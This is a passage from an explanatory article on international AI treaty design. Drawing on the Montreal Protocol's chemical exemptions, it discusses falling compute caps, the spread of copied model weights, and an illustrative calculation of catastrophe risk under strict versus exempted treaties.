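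Even automatic cuts to the cap would work only for a while, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and, eventually, for ordinary computers. After four years, the cap would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps, which could make an approved quantity far too generous within months. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, produced a sevenfold gain on its own, equal to nearly two years of typical progress.

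Scher and colleagues use this argument to justify restricting research as well as computing. It is persuasive if the treaty has to last for decades. For a pause of two or three years, falling caps on computing and close monitoring might be enough, provided that efficiency doesn't improve much faster than in the past. Scher and colleagues would prefer a treaty that limits what models can do instead of how much computation goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

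### Copies and single failures

Using a banned chemical such as methyl bromide consumes it, so an exempted use stops unless someone supplies more. An AI model is a file, and running it doesn't use it up. If someone steals a copy of a model trained under an exemption, they can make more copies. An expiry date on the exemption can stop further training but can't remove copies that have already spread, so controls on storage and release have to be in place before training begins.

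A single excessive exemption may also do more harm with AI than with chemicals. If the Montreal Protocol's parties approved 100 tonnes too much of a chemical, the ozone layer recovered slightly later. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. They note that four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and that most people still consider the treaty a partial success, whereas they would consider a single case of superintelligence a failure.

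Many experts think this danger is smaller than MIRI does. The draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If the main harms of AI are gradual, such as job losses or fraud, total quantities are a reasonable guide and the chemical analogy works better.

The comparison between a strict ban and one with exemptions changes if a single project could cause the whole harm. In the ten-state example, exemptions were worth granting because they left 80 units in use instead of 400. If a strict AI treaty leaves four states outside, and each runs an unsupervised project with a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, the combined risk is about 7.8% a year.

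If an exemption brings in those four states and only they use it, any supervision that makes their projects safer lowers the total risk. If supervision cuts the risk of each project to 1%, the total falls to about 3.9%. But if all ten states claim the exemption, the total rises to 9.6%, which is higher than under the strict treaty. Supervision would then have to cut each project's risk to about 0.8% to match the strict treaty.

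These probabilities are invented, and real projects would differ widely in size and danger. The calculation also assumes that the four states would have stayed out of a strict treaty. But it shows why an exemption that every party can use is more dangerous for AI than for most chemicals. Ten small exempted projects can be riskier than four large ones outside the treaty, even if they use far less computing power in total.
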